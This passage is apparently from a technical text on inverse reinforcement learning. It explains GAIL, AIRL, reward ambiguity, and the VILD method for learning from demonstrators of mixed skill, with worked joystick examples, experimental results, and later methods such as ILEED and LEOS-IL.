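Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced by Ho and Ermon in 2016, trains an ordinary discriminator on state–action pairs without giving it the policy's density. The policy learns to choose actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. GAIL is derived from the same max–min problem, with a particular penalty on the reward. But *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon cared only about the policy, deliberately bypassed recovering a reward, and did not analyse the reward the method learns.

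Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu, Luo and Levine in 2018, restores the policy's density for individual actions:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), are then f(s, a) − log π(a | s). A policy trained with them as its reward maximises the expected value of f plus its own entropy, which is the maximum-entropy objective again. For the expert who picks action 1 80 per cent of the time, a fully trained discriminator gives the following values for actions 1 and 2.

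| | Policy at 50/50 | Policy at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, the usable signal in GAIL | 0.47 and −0.92 | 0 and 0 |
| f in AIRL | −0.22 and −1.61 | −0.22 and −1.61 |

GAIL's discriminator measures how the expert differs from the current policy, so its signal vanishes once the policy succeeds. AIRL's f does not change when this happens, so it keeps the difference of ln 4. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest that this kind of independence from the generator may make training more stable.

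In this one-step example, f equals the reward up to a constant. Over several steps, f is the expert's log-probability, Q(s, a) − V(s), which combines the current reward with future value. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into a reward term and a term that can absorb the future value. They proved that the reward term recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the states are sufficiently connected.

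### Rewards that demonstrations cannot tell apart

The maximum-entropy model rules out some rewards that ordinary optimality allows. If we remove the entropy from the two-action example, the objective becomes 0.8d − max(d, 0), which is largest at d = 0. This selects the all-zero reward, the only one under which an expert who sometimes picks action 2 loses nothing. With entropy included, we can infer how much reward the expert's mistakes lose from how often they occur.

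Several ambiguities remain:

- *Constants.* Adding 5 to the reward of both actions changes nothing.
- *Scale and temperature.* Since only r/α matters, d = ln 4 at α = 1 fits as well as d = 2 ln 4 at α = 2. Demonstrations alone cannot separate a careless expert from one who has little at stake.
- *Shaping.* For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the policy unchanged, because what the agent gains on entering a state it loses on leaving.
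- *Unvisited states.* Gleave and Toyer warn that rewards may agree on everything the demonstrator did and still imply different policies elsewhere.

For rewards that are linear in their parameters, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two parameter settings produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ along a direction in which the max–min objective has no curvature. In the two-action example with a separate reward for each action, moving in that direction raises both rewards equally. The directions with no curvature are the same at every parameter setting, so no amount of data from the same environment removes them.

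These ambiguities matter when the reward has to work in a new environment, but they don't need to be resolved to copy the expert in the same one. Suppose a demonstrator always turns left at a junction because the ward is on the left. A reward for turning left and a reward for reaching the ward fit the demonstrations equally well, but if the ward moves to the right-hand corridor, only the reward for reaching the ward still leads the learner there.

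A small dataset can also leave the likelihood with no maximum at any finite reward. If the expert picks action 1 in all of ten demonstrations, the likelihood keeps rising as d grows. A penalty on large rewards gives a finite estimate, but its size then depends on the penalty.

### Instability and single-level alternatives

Finding the best policy after each reward update is accurate but slow, because it requires solving a reinforcement learning problem each time. According to *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), this nested structure can cause considerable instability and require heavy computation, especially when states and actions are continuous or have many dimensions.

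Alternating small updates takes less computation, but the reward and the policy can oscillate as each adjusts to the other. In the two-action example, suppose the policy is a logistic function of one parameter, and gradient steps update that parameter and d together. Near the solution, the two spiral inwards and repeatedly overshoot unless the policy's learning rate is at least four times the reward's. Without the entropy term, which damps the oscillation, they would circle the solution forever with very small steps and move away from it with larger ones.

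We can remove the inner problem by choosing a form of reward whose best policy is already known. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set r(s, a) = α log p(a | s), where p is any policy. The soft value of every state is then zero, the best policy is p itself, and the max–min objective reduces to α times the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. This single maximisation is behavioural cloning, and it needs neither Z nor an environment. The max–min problem is therefore hard only because we require the reward to have some structure of its own, such as depending on a few features of the road.

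Another option is to keep the structured reward and maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions under the soft-optimal policy for that reward. This gives a single objective, but evaluating it still requires that policy. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its problem in this form and solves it by alternating reward and policy updates, so the computation still includes the inner policy optimisation.

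The extra work is worthwhile when the expert's reward is simpler than the expert's policy. For linear rewards with no flat directions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error of the max–min estimate falls as 1/n with n demonstrations, so quadrupling the demonstrations roughly halves the error. With deterministic dynamics and an expert who fits the model, no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. If a simple policy class fits the expert and no available reward does, they recommend behavioural cloning instead. These results are theoretical, and for random dynamics it is unknown whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and fast enough to run.

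## Learning policy, reward and demonstrator noise together: the VILD objective

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning allows for demonstrators who sometimes choose a worse action, but it assumes that they are all equally skilled and that they meant to take every recorded action. Recordings from a mixture of experts and amateurs violate both assumptions. VILD, which Tangkaratt and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates the size of each demonstrator's errors while it learns the reward and the policy. *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2020) revised the method.

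VILD requires a label for who made each recording, but not for how skilled that person is. If the labels are missing, a simple fallback is to treat every recording as the work of a different person.

### Intended and executed actions

In VILD's model, demonstrator k sees the state s and draws an intended action a from an optimal policy shared by all demonstrators. The demonstrator then executes an action u, drawn from a Gaussian noise model N(a, C(k)), and u determines the next state. The recordings contain s, u and k, so a is a latent variable. The covariance C(k), the expertise parameter, is small for a skilled demonstrator. VILD estimates a separate variance for each action dimension.

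Suppose two people steer the hospital robot down a corridor with a joystick, and a is how far they mean to steer from the centre line. The reward is −a²/2, so at a temperature of 1 the intended actions have mean 0 and variance 1. The skilled operator has a noise variance of C = 0.25, and the novice has C = 4. Slips are independent of intentions, so the variances add, and the executed actions have variances of 1.25 and 5. A method that copies an equal mix of their actions learns a policy with variance 3.125, although both operators' intended actions have variance 1.

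VILD assumes that each demonstrator's errors average zero, so it can't represent someone who consistently steers too far left. It also assumes that all demonstrators have the same intentions, whatever their skill. It therefore can't represent a novice who keeps further from a staircase than an expert would because they know their hand shakes. The Gaussian noise distribution is easier to change. Tangkaratt and colleagues chose it because it is reasonable for human movement, but they also derive a version with a Laplace distribution, which suits demonstrators who occasionally make very large errors. A later method, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), models error in the reward that each demonstrator pursues instead of in the executed action.

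There is a simpler way to estimate C(k), which is to fit a policy and the noise together by maximising the likelihood of the executed actions:

log ∫ π(a | s) N(u; a, C(k)) da

A single evidence lower bound is enough here, and every update can raise it, so estimating the noise is not what makes VILD a max–min problem. But mistakes compound with this approach, as they do in behavioural cloning. VILD avoids this by learning a reward, replacing π(a | s) in the integral with exp(r(s, a)). These exponentials do not add up to 1, so the partition function reappears.

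### Inferring what the demonstrator meant

The probability of a recording under the model is

(1/Z) p(k) p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, uₜ) ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a)) N(uₜ; a, C(k)) da

Leaving out terms that do not depend on the reward or the noise, the average log-likelihood is f − g, where

f = E_D Σₜ log ∫ exp(r(sₜ, a)) N(uₜ; a, C(k)) da

g = log Z

The integral in f covers every action that the demonstrator might have intended. To avoid computing it, VILD introduces a variational distribution q(a | s, u, k), which estimates the intended action from the executed one. Jensen's inequality then gives an ordinary evidence lower bound, F ≤ f:

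F = E_D Σₜ { E_q[r(sₜ, a) + log N(uₜ; a, C(k))] + H(q) }

The bound is exact when q is proportional to exp(r(s, a)) N(u; a, C(k)), so the best q gives more probability to an intended action a when its reward is higher and when it is closer to u, the action the demonstrator took.

Suppose each operator steers by u = 2. The best q has exponent −a²/2 − (2 − a)²/(2C), so it is a Gaussian with mean 2/(1 + C) and variance C/(1 + C). The inferred intention is 1.6 for the skilled operator, whose swerve was mostly deliberate, and 0.4 for the novice, whose swerve was mostly a slip. VILD's reward update raises the reward of these inferred intentions instead of the executed actions, so the novice's swerve adds little to the reward for a hard turn.

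Only the immediate reward enters q. The next state depends on u, which the recording already contains, so later events give no further evidence about a. This can produce odd results. Suppose the penalty applies to the robot's position after the move, −u²/2, and the intended action carries no reward. Without slips, this reward and the earlier one would lead to the same behaviour, but the novice's inferred intention is now 2 instead of 0.4. The executed actions also have variance 1 under the model whatever the value of C, because exact inference is again optimistic. Conditioning on optimality makes slips that happen to end well more likely.

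Tangkaratt and colleagues justify their model by saying that the optimal policy should choose the intended actions with probability proportional to the exponential of the total reward. In general, that probability also depends on future value. The proportionality holds if the learned reward already includes this value, as it does when the reward is the logarithm of a policy.

### The second bound and the max–min problem

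The partition function Z covers all demonstrators, states, intended actions and executed actions. Its bound treats a and u as two parts of one action, chosen by a policy π(a, u | s, k):

G = E_π Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + log N(uₜ; aₜ, C(k)) − log π(aₜ, uₜ | sₜ, k)] ≤ g

Since g has a minus sign in the likelihood, VILD maximises F − G over the reward, C(k) and q, and minimises it over the policy.

F − G is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the log-likelihood. A poor q makes it too low, and a poor policy makes it too high:

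F − G = (f − g) − (gap in F) + (gap in G)

The novice's action u = 2 has a true log-likelihood of −2.12 under a Gaussian with variance 5. In the table below, "poor q" has variance 0.8 and is centred on the executed action, 2. Under "poor policy", the intended actions have mean 1 instead of 0.

| q | Policy | F − G |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | −2.12 |
| Poor | Exact | −3.72 |
| Exact | Poor | −1.62 |
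| Poor | Poor | −3.22 |

A change in F − G during training could therefore mean a better reward, a better q or a worse policy. The objective is reliable only when both gaps are small. Tangkaratt and colleagues acknowledge that a limited family of distributions or a local optimum can leave gaps, but they expect neural networks to make the bounds reasonably accurate.

The VILD paper also writes g = max G, based on results in Levine's tutorial. Those results give equality when the dynamics are deterministic, but usually not when they are random. Equality also requires the soft value to be the same for every starting state and demonstrator, because the policy can't choose either.

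Differences between demonstrators introduce an error that ordinary control does not have. Suppose the skilled operator's soft value is 0 and the novice's is −4, and each makes half the recordings. Then log Z is log(½ + ½e⁻⁴) = −0.68, while the largest G is the plain average, −2. Under the exact model, 98 per cent of recordings should come from the skilled operator, since optimality is more likely when that operator is demonstrating. But the actual shares depend on whom the researchers recruited. The average is therefore the better quantity for learning a reward, as it was for chance in the environment, and treating log Z and the largest G as equal does little harm. Because they are not equal, however, VILD optimises a different objective from the likelihood it starts with.

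### The practical objective

A policy that chose both a and u would be awkward to train, and nobody needs a robot that has learned to slip. VILD therefore fixes the second part:

π(a, u | s, k) = π(a | s) N(u; a, C₀)

Here C₀ is a small covariance that the designer sets in advance (Tangkaratt and colleagues write it as Σ). The 2020 version allows a different value for each demonstrator. The 2019 experiments used 10⁻⁸ in every dimension, so the robot executes almost exactly what the policy chooses.

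Substituting the Gaussians and dropping constants gives the objective, written here for a single action dimension:

J = E_D Σₜ { E_q[r(sₜ, a) − (uₜ − a)²/(2C(k))] + H(q) } − E_π Σₜ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)] + (T/2) E_k[C₀/C(k)]

The first part comes from the demonstrations. The second is the policy's maximum-entropy objective, with a minus sign. The third is left over from fixing the noise at C₀.

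If q and the noise model both put all their probability on a = u, the terms in q and C(k) disappear and J becomes the max–min objective of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Tangkaratt and colleagues therefore expect VILD and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to perform similarly when every demonstration is good.

Training starts with 1,000 steps of least-squares regression that move the mean of q towards the executed actions. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

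1. Sample actions from the policy, add noise with covariance C₀, execute them and store the results.
2. Adjust q to raise J.
3. Adjust each C(k) to raise J plus a regularisation term.
4. Adjust the reward, raising it for the inferred intentions and lowering it for the policy's own actions.
5. Improve the policy under the new reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The updates alternate, so the reward can change faster than the policy. Early in training, the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories hardly overlap, and a flexible reward can diverge to plus infinity on the demonstrations and minus infinity on the trajectories. Tangkaratt and colleagues found that penalizing the reward's gradient was not enough to prevent this, so they also passed the reward through a sigmoid function to keep it bounded.

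Step 4 can use importance sampling, which selects skilled demonstrators more often. The probability of selecting demonstrator k is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries of C(k)⁻¹. If C is 0.25 for the skilled operator and 4 for the novice, the skilled operator supplies 94 per cent of the samples and the novice 6 per cent. Ordinary importance weights would cancel this preference by multiplying the skilled operator's samples by 0.53 and the novice's by 8.5. VILD caps the weights at 1, which reduces the novice's weight from 8.5 to 1, so the skilled operator has 8.5 times as much influence on the reward as the novice.

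The capped update no longer follows the gradient of J. It also reduces the total weight of the demonstrations to 0.56, while the policy's actions keep a weight of 1, and this imbalance pushes all rewards down until the sigmoid stops them. The 2020 version argues that the bias may help when the noise model is wrong, because the learned reward will at least be high for the more skilled demonstrators. This holds only if the estimates of C(k) are roughly right relative to one another.

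### Why C(k) needs a regulariser

The regularisation term in step 3 is −½ log C(k) per time step, or half the log-determinant of C(k)⁻¹ when there are several dimensions. Tangkaratt and colleagues explain that without this term the covariance can become too large and learning degenerates. They note that J already penalises large covariances through the term C₀/(2C(k)), but too weakly because C₀ is small.

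The algebra in the appendix suggests a more basic cause. A Gaussian log-density includes the term −½ log C, which penalizes a wide noise model for spreading its probability thinly. This term appears in F through the noise model, and in G because G uses the same noise model to evaluate the deviations that the policy's fixed noise produces. Subtracting G from F therefore cancels the penalty.

Let m be the average of (u − a)² for one demonstrator, over the recordings and over q. What remains of J for that demonstrator, per step, is

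−(m − C₀)/(2C)

If m is larger than C₀, this expression rises towards zero as C grows, so C increases without limit. If m is smaller than C₀, the expression rises without limit as C shrinks to zero. For a given q, no value of C₀ produces a finite, positive best C, so a larger C₀ would not have solved the problem.

Adding the regulariser gives

−(m − C₀)/(2C) − ½ log C

Its derivative is (m − C₀)/(2C²) − 1/(2C), which is zero at C = m − C₀. The estimated noise is then the average squared distance between executed and inferred actions, minus the small noise already in the policy. In several dimensions, the same formula applies to each variance separately.

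The table shows how J changes with C for the novice, whose executed actions have variance 5. The reward is fixed at −a²/2, and q and the policy are the best available for each C.

| C | Average log-likelihood | J | J with the regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.52 | −1.60 | −1.60 |
| 4 | −2.22 | −0.61 | −1.30 |
| 10 | −2.35 | −0.27 | −1.43 |
| 100 | −3.25 | −0.03 | −2.33 |

Without the regulariser, J keeps rising as C increases past 4, where the likelihood peaks. With it, J differs from the log-likelihood only by a constant, 0.92, and a negligible term in C₀. In this one-step problem, the regulariser therefore restores exactly what the fixed policy noise removed, rather than merely favouring small covariances.

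The reason is the frozen-policy problem described in the previous section. The gap in G is at least the KL divergence from the policy's fixed noise N(0, C₀) to the demonstrator's noise N(0, C). With C₀ = 10⁻⁸, this divergence is 8.0 per step and action dimension for the skilled operator and 9.4 for the novice. The policy can't close the gap because its noise is fixed. Raising C widens the gap, and J rises with it even though the fit to the data gets worse.

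Setting C₀ equal to C(k) would close the gap without a regulariser, but the policy would then train with the demonstrator's level of action noise. Over several steps, noise in the demonstrator's actions also changes which states the demonstrator reaches, so Z depends on C(k) through those states too. The regulariser does not restore this dependence.

The formula C = m − C₀ makes sense only if m exceeds C₀. In the novice's example, if C starts below about 0.00005, repeated updates shrink it further instead of raising it to 4. This threshold is low because C₀ is tiny, so the problem should matter only for nearly perfect demonstrators or very poor starting values.

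The cancellation also matters for an extension in the 2019 appendix, where C(s, k) depends on the state. The term −½ log C(s, k) stays in the policy's objective there, so the policy would avoid states in which demonstrators are clumsy, as Tangkaratt and colleagues point out. They suggest that this might improve exploration. But the term remains only because the policy's noise is fixed at C₀. If the policy's noise matched the demonstrator's in each state, the term would cancel, and clumsiness would affect the policy's objective only through its consequences.

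### The two entropies and the noise terms

VILD's objective contains two entropy terms, both of which come from Jensen's inequality. The entropy of q, in F, measures uncertainty about what a demonstrator intended, and the entropy of π, in G, measures how varied the agent's actions are.

Without the entropy of q, the best q would be a single guess at the intended action, and VILD would underestimate the noise. In the novice's case the guess is u/(1 + C), so m = 5C²/(1 + C)². Repeatedly setting C = m then converges to 2.62 instead of 4 when C starts at 1, and to zero when C starts below 0.38. With the full q, m also includes the variance C/(1 + C), and the updates from C = 1 give 1.75, 2.66 and 3.37, and converge to 4. The cruder version of expectation–maximisation made the same error with the nurse's deliveries.

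| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| H(q) | Keeps several possible intentions in play for each executed action |
| −(u − a)²/(2C(k)) | Ties the inferred intention to the executed action, tightly for skilled demonstrators |
| −½ log C(k) | Stops VILD from explaining everything as slips |
| −log π(a \| s) | Spreads the policy over good actions and helps to estimate log Z |
| Added noise with covariance C₀ | Lets one policy stand in for the intended and executed actions |
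| C₀/(2C(k)) | Corrects the estimate of C(k) by C₀, a negligible amount here |

### Which noise levels the data can determine

Even with unlimited recordings, we could not determine how skilled either operator is in the joystick example. If the reward is −a²/(2v), the intended actions have variance v, and the executed actions of demonstrator k have variance v + C(k). We can learn only these sums, 1.25 and 5, from the recordings, so adding a constant to v and subtracting it from every C(k) does not change the fit.

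| Reward | Variance of intentions | C, skilled | C, novice | Inferred intention when the skilled operator executes 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −a² | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| −a²/2 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.6 |
| −0.4a² | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 2 |

The difference between the operators is 3.75 in every row, so differences in skill and the ranking are identifiable, but absolute skill levels are not. The rows range from one extreme where the skilled operator never slips and the task allows a good deal of wandering to another where the reward requires great precision and both operators often miss.

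VILD's importance sampling uses the ratio of the variances, so it depends on the absolute levels. The skilled operator would supply 86 per cent of the samples under the first row, 94 per cent under the second and a share approaching 100 per cent under the third, although all three rows describe the same data.

Preference learning has a similar ambiguity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that a human labeller's precision is not identifiable without a reward function for calibration. In the joystick example, a few states in which everyone knew the right action would provide that calibration, because any deviation from that action would be a slip.

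Data can sometimes resolve this ambiguity. Gassiat, Le Corff and Lehéricy (2020), in *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals*, prove that data can determine both a signal and its noise, even if nothing is known about the shape of the noise. Their theorem requires the noise to be independent of the signal and to have two independent parts. The corresponding parts of the signal must depend on each other, in a technical sense, and the signal must have lighter tails than a Gaussian. Here the signal is the intended action, and a robot arm whose joints must move together, within fixed limits, could meet these conditions.

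The exchange in the table is impossible if the intentions have light tails. Moving some noise from C(k) into the intentions would mean blurring them with a Gaussian, which would give them Gaussian tails. VILD's own policy is a Gaussian with independent dimensions, so in any one state it satisfies neither condition on the signal. A policy with bounded, correlated actions would be a better candidate for estimating absolute skill.

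Repeated measurements would also help. Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024) prove in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise* that two noisy measurements of the same signal identify both the signal and the noise, provided that the errors are independent and the signal's tails are not too heavy. If both operators tried to execute the same intended action on each trial, the covariance of their executed actions would be v = 1, and subtracting it from 1.25 and 5 would give the true noise levels. In VILD's model, each demonstrator draws a separate intention, so this covariance is zero within a state.

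Both theorems hold only up to a translation. If every operator steers 0.3 too far to the left, we cannot tell from the recordings alone whether they meant to. Identifiability also doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. For bounded signals and noise of unknown shape, Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues show that the best possible error in estimating the signal's density falls very slowly, as a power of log log n / log n. VILD makes the problem easier by assuming Gaussian noise, but that assumption may be wrong.

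Ambiguity in the reward adds to the difficulty. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, for fixed dynamics and discounting, behaviour determines a reward only up to shaping. Shaping doesn't matter for ordinary imitation, but in VILD it can change the inferred intentions, as it did when the steering penalty moved from the intended action to the robot's later position. With the penalty on the later position, every C fits equally well, so even the ranking of the operators can't be identified. VILD can learn about skill only if its reward depends directly on the intended action.

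### VILD and soft actor-critic, term by term

VILD can use soft actor-critic (SAC) for step 5. In their 2019 experiments, Tangkaratt and colleagues used SAC for a simulated humanoid and trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) for the other tasks. TRPO limits how far the policy moves in each update and learns only from newly collected data. With the reward held fixed, VILD's policy update solves the same problem as SAC, except for the small noise C₀.

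| | SAC | VILD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Returned by the environment | Learned from inferred intentions |
| Entropy of the policy | Raises the objective | Lowers J, which the policy minimises |
| Entropy of intentions, H(q) | None | Raises J |
| Spread of the policy, σ(s) | Learned, and rewarded through entropy | The same, under the learned reward |
| Noise of the demonstrators, C(k) | None | Estimated from recordings |
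| Noise added when acting | None beyond the policy's own | C₀, which earns no entropy |
| Form of the problem | Maximise a bound | Max–min |

The policy's σ(s) and the demonstrator's C(k) both describe Gaussian spread, but the spread comes from different sources. In the joystick example, SAC with the true reward and α = 1 would learn a policy with variance 1, because the entropy term favours varied actions when they lose little reward. The novice's further variance of 4 belongs to C(k), and the robot should not reproduce it. If VILD attributes too little of the variation to C(k), the learned reward becomes too flat, and SAC spreads its actions too widely even though it optimises its objective correctly.

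The stored data also differ. VILD's buffer holds the policy's chosen action a, not the slightly noisy action the robot executed, so SAC treats the added noise as part of the environment. The buffer holds no rewards, because the reward changes from round to round and stored values would be out of date.

The temperature α is harder to interpret in VILD. Tangkaratt and colleagues set it to 0.0001 with TRPO and used SAC's automatic tuning for the humanoid. They note that including α in VILD amounts to dividing the reward by α and raising the noise density to the power 1/α. Raising a Gaussian to that power changes its shape in the same way as multiplying its covariance by α. At α = 0.0001, an estimate of C = 4 would then describe slips with a variance of only 0.0004. C(k) is therefore the covariance of the slips only if α is 1 or applies to the policy's entropy alone. A very small α throughout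 the objective would also reduce q to almost a single guess, as in the case where the estimate for the novice settled at 2.62 instead of 4.

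## What VILD's noise estimates achieved, and what later methods changed

VILD uses its noise estimates both to infer what each demonstrator meant to do and to sample skilled demonstrators more often. In the original experiments, most of the improvement came from the sampling. Those experiments provide little evidence about demonstrators who keep making the same mistake, a problem that several later methods address.

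### Ten simulated demonstrators

For the 2019 version, Tangkaratt and colleagues trained an expert with the true reward on each of four simulated bodies: HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Ant, Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and Humanoid. They created ten demonstrators per task by adding noise to the expert's actions, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. On HalfCheetah, the expert scored 4,624, the demonstrator with the least noise scored 4,311, and the one with the most noise scored −177.

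There were two kinds of noise. Gaussian noise had the same variance throughout, as VILD assumes. "Growing" noise increased during a run and with the size of the action, as errors in human movement do.

The competing methods included maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, GAIL and AIRL, none of which estimates the demonstrators' skill, and InfoGAIL, which learns several policies and selects among them with a "context" variable. The table shows average returns over the last 100 updates, with five runs per method. The second column is the plain average of the ten demonstrators' returns.

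| Task and noise | Average demonstrator | VILD, weighted sampling | VILD, unweighted | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Gaussian | 1,546 | 4,559 | 1,848 | 1,244 (InfoGAIL) |
| HalfCheetah, growing | 1,151 | 4,394 | 1,159 | 2,664 (InfoGAIL) |
| Ant, Gaussian | 1,033 | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 (AIRL) |
| Ant, growing | 1,018 | 3,396 | 1,072 | 1,357 (AIRL) |
| Walker2d, Gaussian | 1,904 | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,795 (maximum entropy) |
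| Walker2d, growing | 1,261 | 3,115 | 1,244 | 1,041 (InfoGAIL) |
| Humanoid, Gaussian | 2,946 | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 (AIRL) |
| Humanoid, growing | 1,872 | 4,600 | 3,610 | 4,212 (AIRL) |

### Choosing data by estimated skill

On tasks other than Humanoid, weighted sampling multiplied VILD's return by 1.6 to 3.8. Without it, VILD roughly tied with AIRL on Ant with Gaussian noise, and with growing noise it did about as well as the average demonstrator on three tasks. The noise estimates were almost the same with and without weighted sampling, so the unweighted version had the same information about skill but did not use it to choose data.

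VILD's returns were probably poor because it corrects a demonstrator's actions but not the states they lead to. A shaky demonstrator often puts the robot in awkward positions that an expert would avoid. Even if VILD infers the intended action perfectly, it still raises the reward for acting in those positions. The exact partition function would offset this, but VILD's practical objective subtracts only the rewards of its own policy, which rarely slips into them.

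Weighted sampling avoids most of these states by drawing mainly from the best demonstrators. If the estimates equalled the true variances, the steadiest demonstrator would supply 95 per cent of the samples. Even after VILD caps the importance weights, the best three would account for 98 per cent of the demonstrations' influence on the reward, so the method would nearly discard the other seven. The 2019 comparison lacks a control that runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on the three demonstrators VILD ranks highest, so it does not measure how much the inferred intentions add once the data are well chosen.

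The exception is Humanoid with Gaussian noise, where weighted sampling lowered the return. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect that bias in the sampling caused this. The demonstrators' scores may explain why being selective helped less on this task. A demonstrator with a noise level of 0.4 earned 5,220, slightly more than the expert's 5,093. In the 2020 version, Tangkaratt and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on Humanoid between VILD and most of its competitors.

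The VILD paper also tested a supervised method with the same noise model but no learned reward. This method handled poor demonstrations better than behavioural cloning did, but its small mistakes still compounded, and it did worse than the version of VILD that uses weighted sampling.

### Accuracy, and tests with the wrong noise model

With Gaussian noise, VILD ranked the ten demonstrators accurately. Its variance estimates were close to the true ones, except for the least skilled demonstrators, whose recordings differ greatly from one another.

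This accuracy is possible when the steadiest demonstrator's actions hardly vary in a given state. Intentions cannot vary more than those actions do, so little ambiguity remains about absolute noise levels. Recordings can otherwise leave these levels undetermined, as they did for the joystick operators.

The 2019 version of the paper calls VILD's model misspecified for the growing noise because the true variance changes with time and action, while the 2020 version counts this noise among the cases where the Gaussian model is correct. Both descriptions are defensible, because the noise is Gaussian at each step but its variance is not constant. Returns were lower with growing noise on the first three tasks, but the demonstrators' returns were lower too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a wrong noise model from that of worse data.

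The 2020 version added two harder tests, with results shown as learning curves. In Lunar Lander, Tangkaratt and colleagues perturbed the parameters of a good policy instead of its actions, which produces non-Gaussian errors. VILD with weighted sampling learned a good policy and beat GAIL and InfoGAIL. It also gave the three best demonstrators smaller variances than the three worst.

The other test used about 5,000 state–action pairs from crowdsourced demonstrations, in which people moved a robot arm towards an object. VILD with weighted sampling beat every method except InfoGAIL with its best context, which matched it in the end but fluctuated between good and poor performance. Choosing that context requires the true reward, which is unavailable in practice. Without weighted sampling, VILD did worse than both InfoGAIL and VAIL, a variant of GAIL. This is the only evidence from human demonstrators,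 and their true skill was unknown, so it cannot show whether the noise estimates were right.

### Mistakes that do not average out

VILD's noise model assumes that errors average zero. It can represent the errors of a trembling hand, which vary from moment to moment and average out, but not systematic errors. For example, a driver may always brake late, or a porter may always take the stairs because he has never heard of the service lift.

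Suppose two people steer the hospital robot with a joystick, and both have intentions that vary around the centre line with a variance of 1. The first person's slips have a variance of only 0.01, but this person always steers 1 unit too far left. The second person's slips have a variance of 4 and no bias. They supply equal amounts of data. The table shows the maximum-likelihood fit of a zero-mean noise model that fixes the variance of intentions at 1 and estimates where the reward peaks.

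| | Truth | Zero-mean fit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the reward | Centre line | 0.85 to the left |
| Noise variance, steady operator | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Noise variance, shaky operator | 4 | 4.72 |

The model wrongly treats consistency as skill, so it moves the reward most of the way towards the steady operator's mistake. VILD's sampling rule would then take 99 per cent of its samples from that operator. More recordings from the same two people would not help, but recordings from more operators might, if their biases pointed in different directions.

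Lunar Lander came closest to testing this problem, because its perturbations were one-sided, so they did not average to zero. However, the worse demonstrators' perturbations were both larger and more variable, so low variability was still a sign of skill. A demonstrator who is consistently wrong would be a harder test.

### Quality scores and skill that depends on the state

Someone who knows the task can spot a repeated mistake. In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) propose two methods that use confidence scores for the quality of demonstrations, one based on importance weighting and the other on GAIL. They report that scoring only a small portion of the demonstrations significantly improves imitation. A low score could mark the steady operator's recordings as poor without assuming anything about noise. But someone has to supply the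 scores, and Tangkaratt and colleagues object that such information can be scarce or unreliable.

ILEED, a 2022 method by Beliaev and colleagues, needs no scores and lets a demonstrator's skill vary with the state, so a driver can be good on motorways and poor at parking. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Imitating the Imperfect*, which proposes a competing method. ILEED learns a vector for each state and another for each demonstrator, and a sigmoid function of their inner product gives that demonstrator's skill in that state. It then models the demonstrator's behaviour as a mixture of the optimal policy and random actions. For continuous actions, a much wider version of the policy replaces the random actions.

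ILEED can therefore learn where a demonstrator makes mistakes, but it still treats the mistakes as random. Like behavioural cloning, it also trains without interacting with the environment. Pan and colleagues say that its skill estimates can become severely biased when demonstrators visit different parts of the state space.

### A mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour

The method that Pan and colleagues propose, LEOS-IL, replaces random errors with an unknown suboptimal policy. Let w(k) be the share of demonstrator k's state–action pairs that come from the optimal policy. The distribution of that demonstrator's data is

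ρₖ(s, a) = w(k) ρ*(s, a) + (1 − w(k)) ρ′(s, a)

where ρ* and ρ′ are the distributions of pairs under the optimal and suboptimal policies. All demonstrators share these two distributions and differ only in w(k).

Each state-action pair is labelled with the demonstrator who produced it, but not with whether it is good or bad. LEOS-IL trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator from the state and action, then converts the prediction into a probability that the pair is optimal. Suppose two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, and the optimal policy produces 90% of one's pairs and 10% of the other's. The probability that a pair came from the better demonstrator is 0.9 if only the optimal policy produces it, and 0.1 if only the suboptimal policy does. If the classifier gives the better demonstrator a probability of 0.7, the pair is optimal with probability (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75.

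Since the shares are unknown, the algorithm starts them at random values. It then alternates between training the classifier with the current shares and setting each w(k) to the fraction of demonstrator k's pairs that are more likely optimal than not. This resembles expectation–maximisation, but it discards uncertainty in the same way as the cruder scheme that got the nurse's deliveries wrong.

Sometimes the estimated shares collapse to nearly the same value, and the algorithm restarts. The algorithm can also swap the optimal and suboptimal policies, because the swapped version fits the data equally well. An expert checks five pairs to determine which policy is which, although one pair was enough on Ant.

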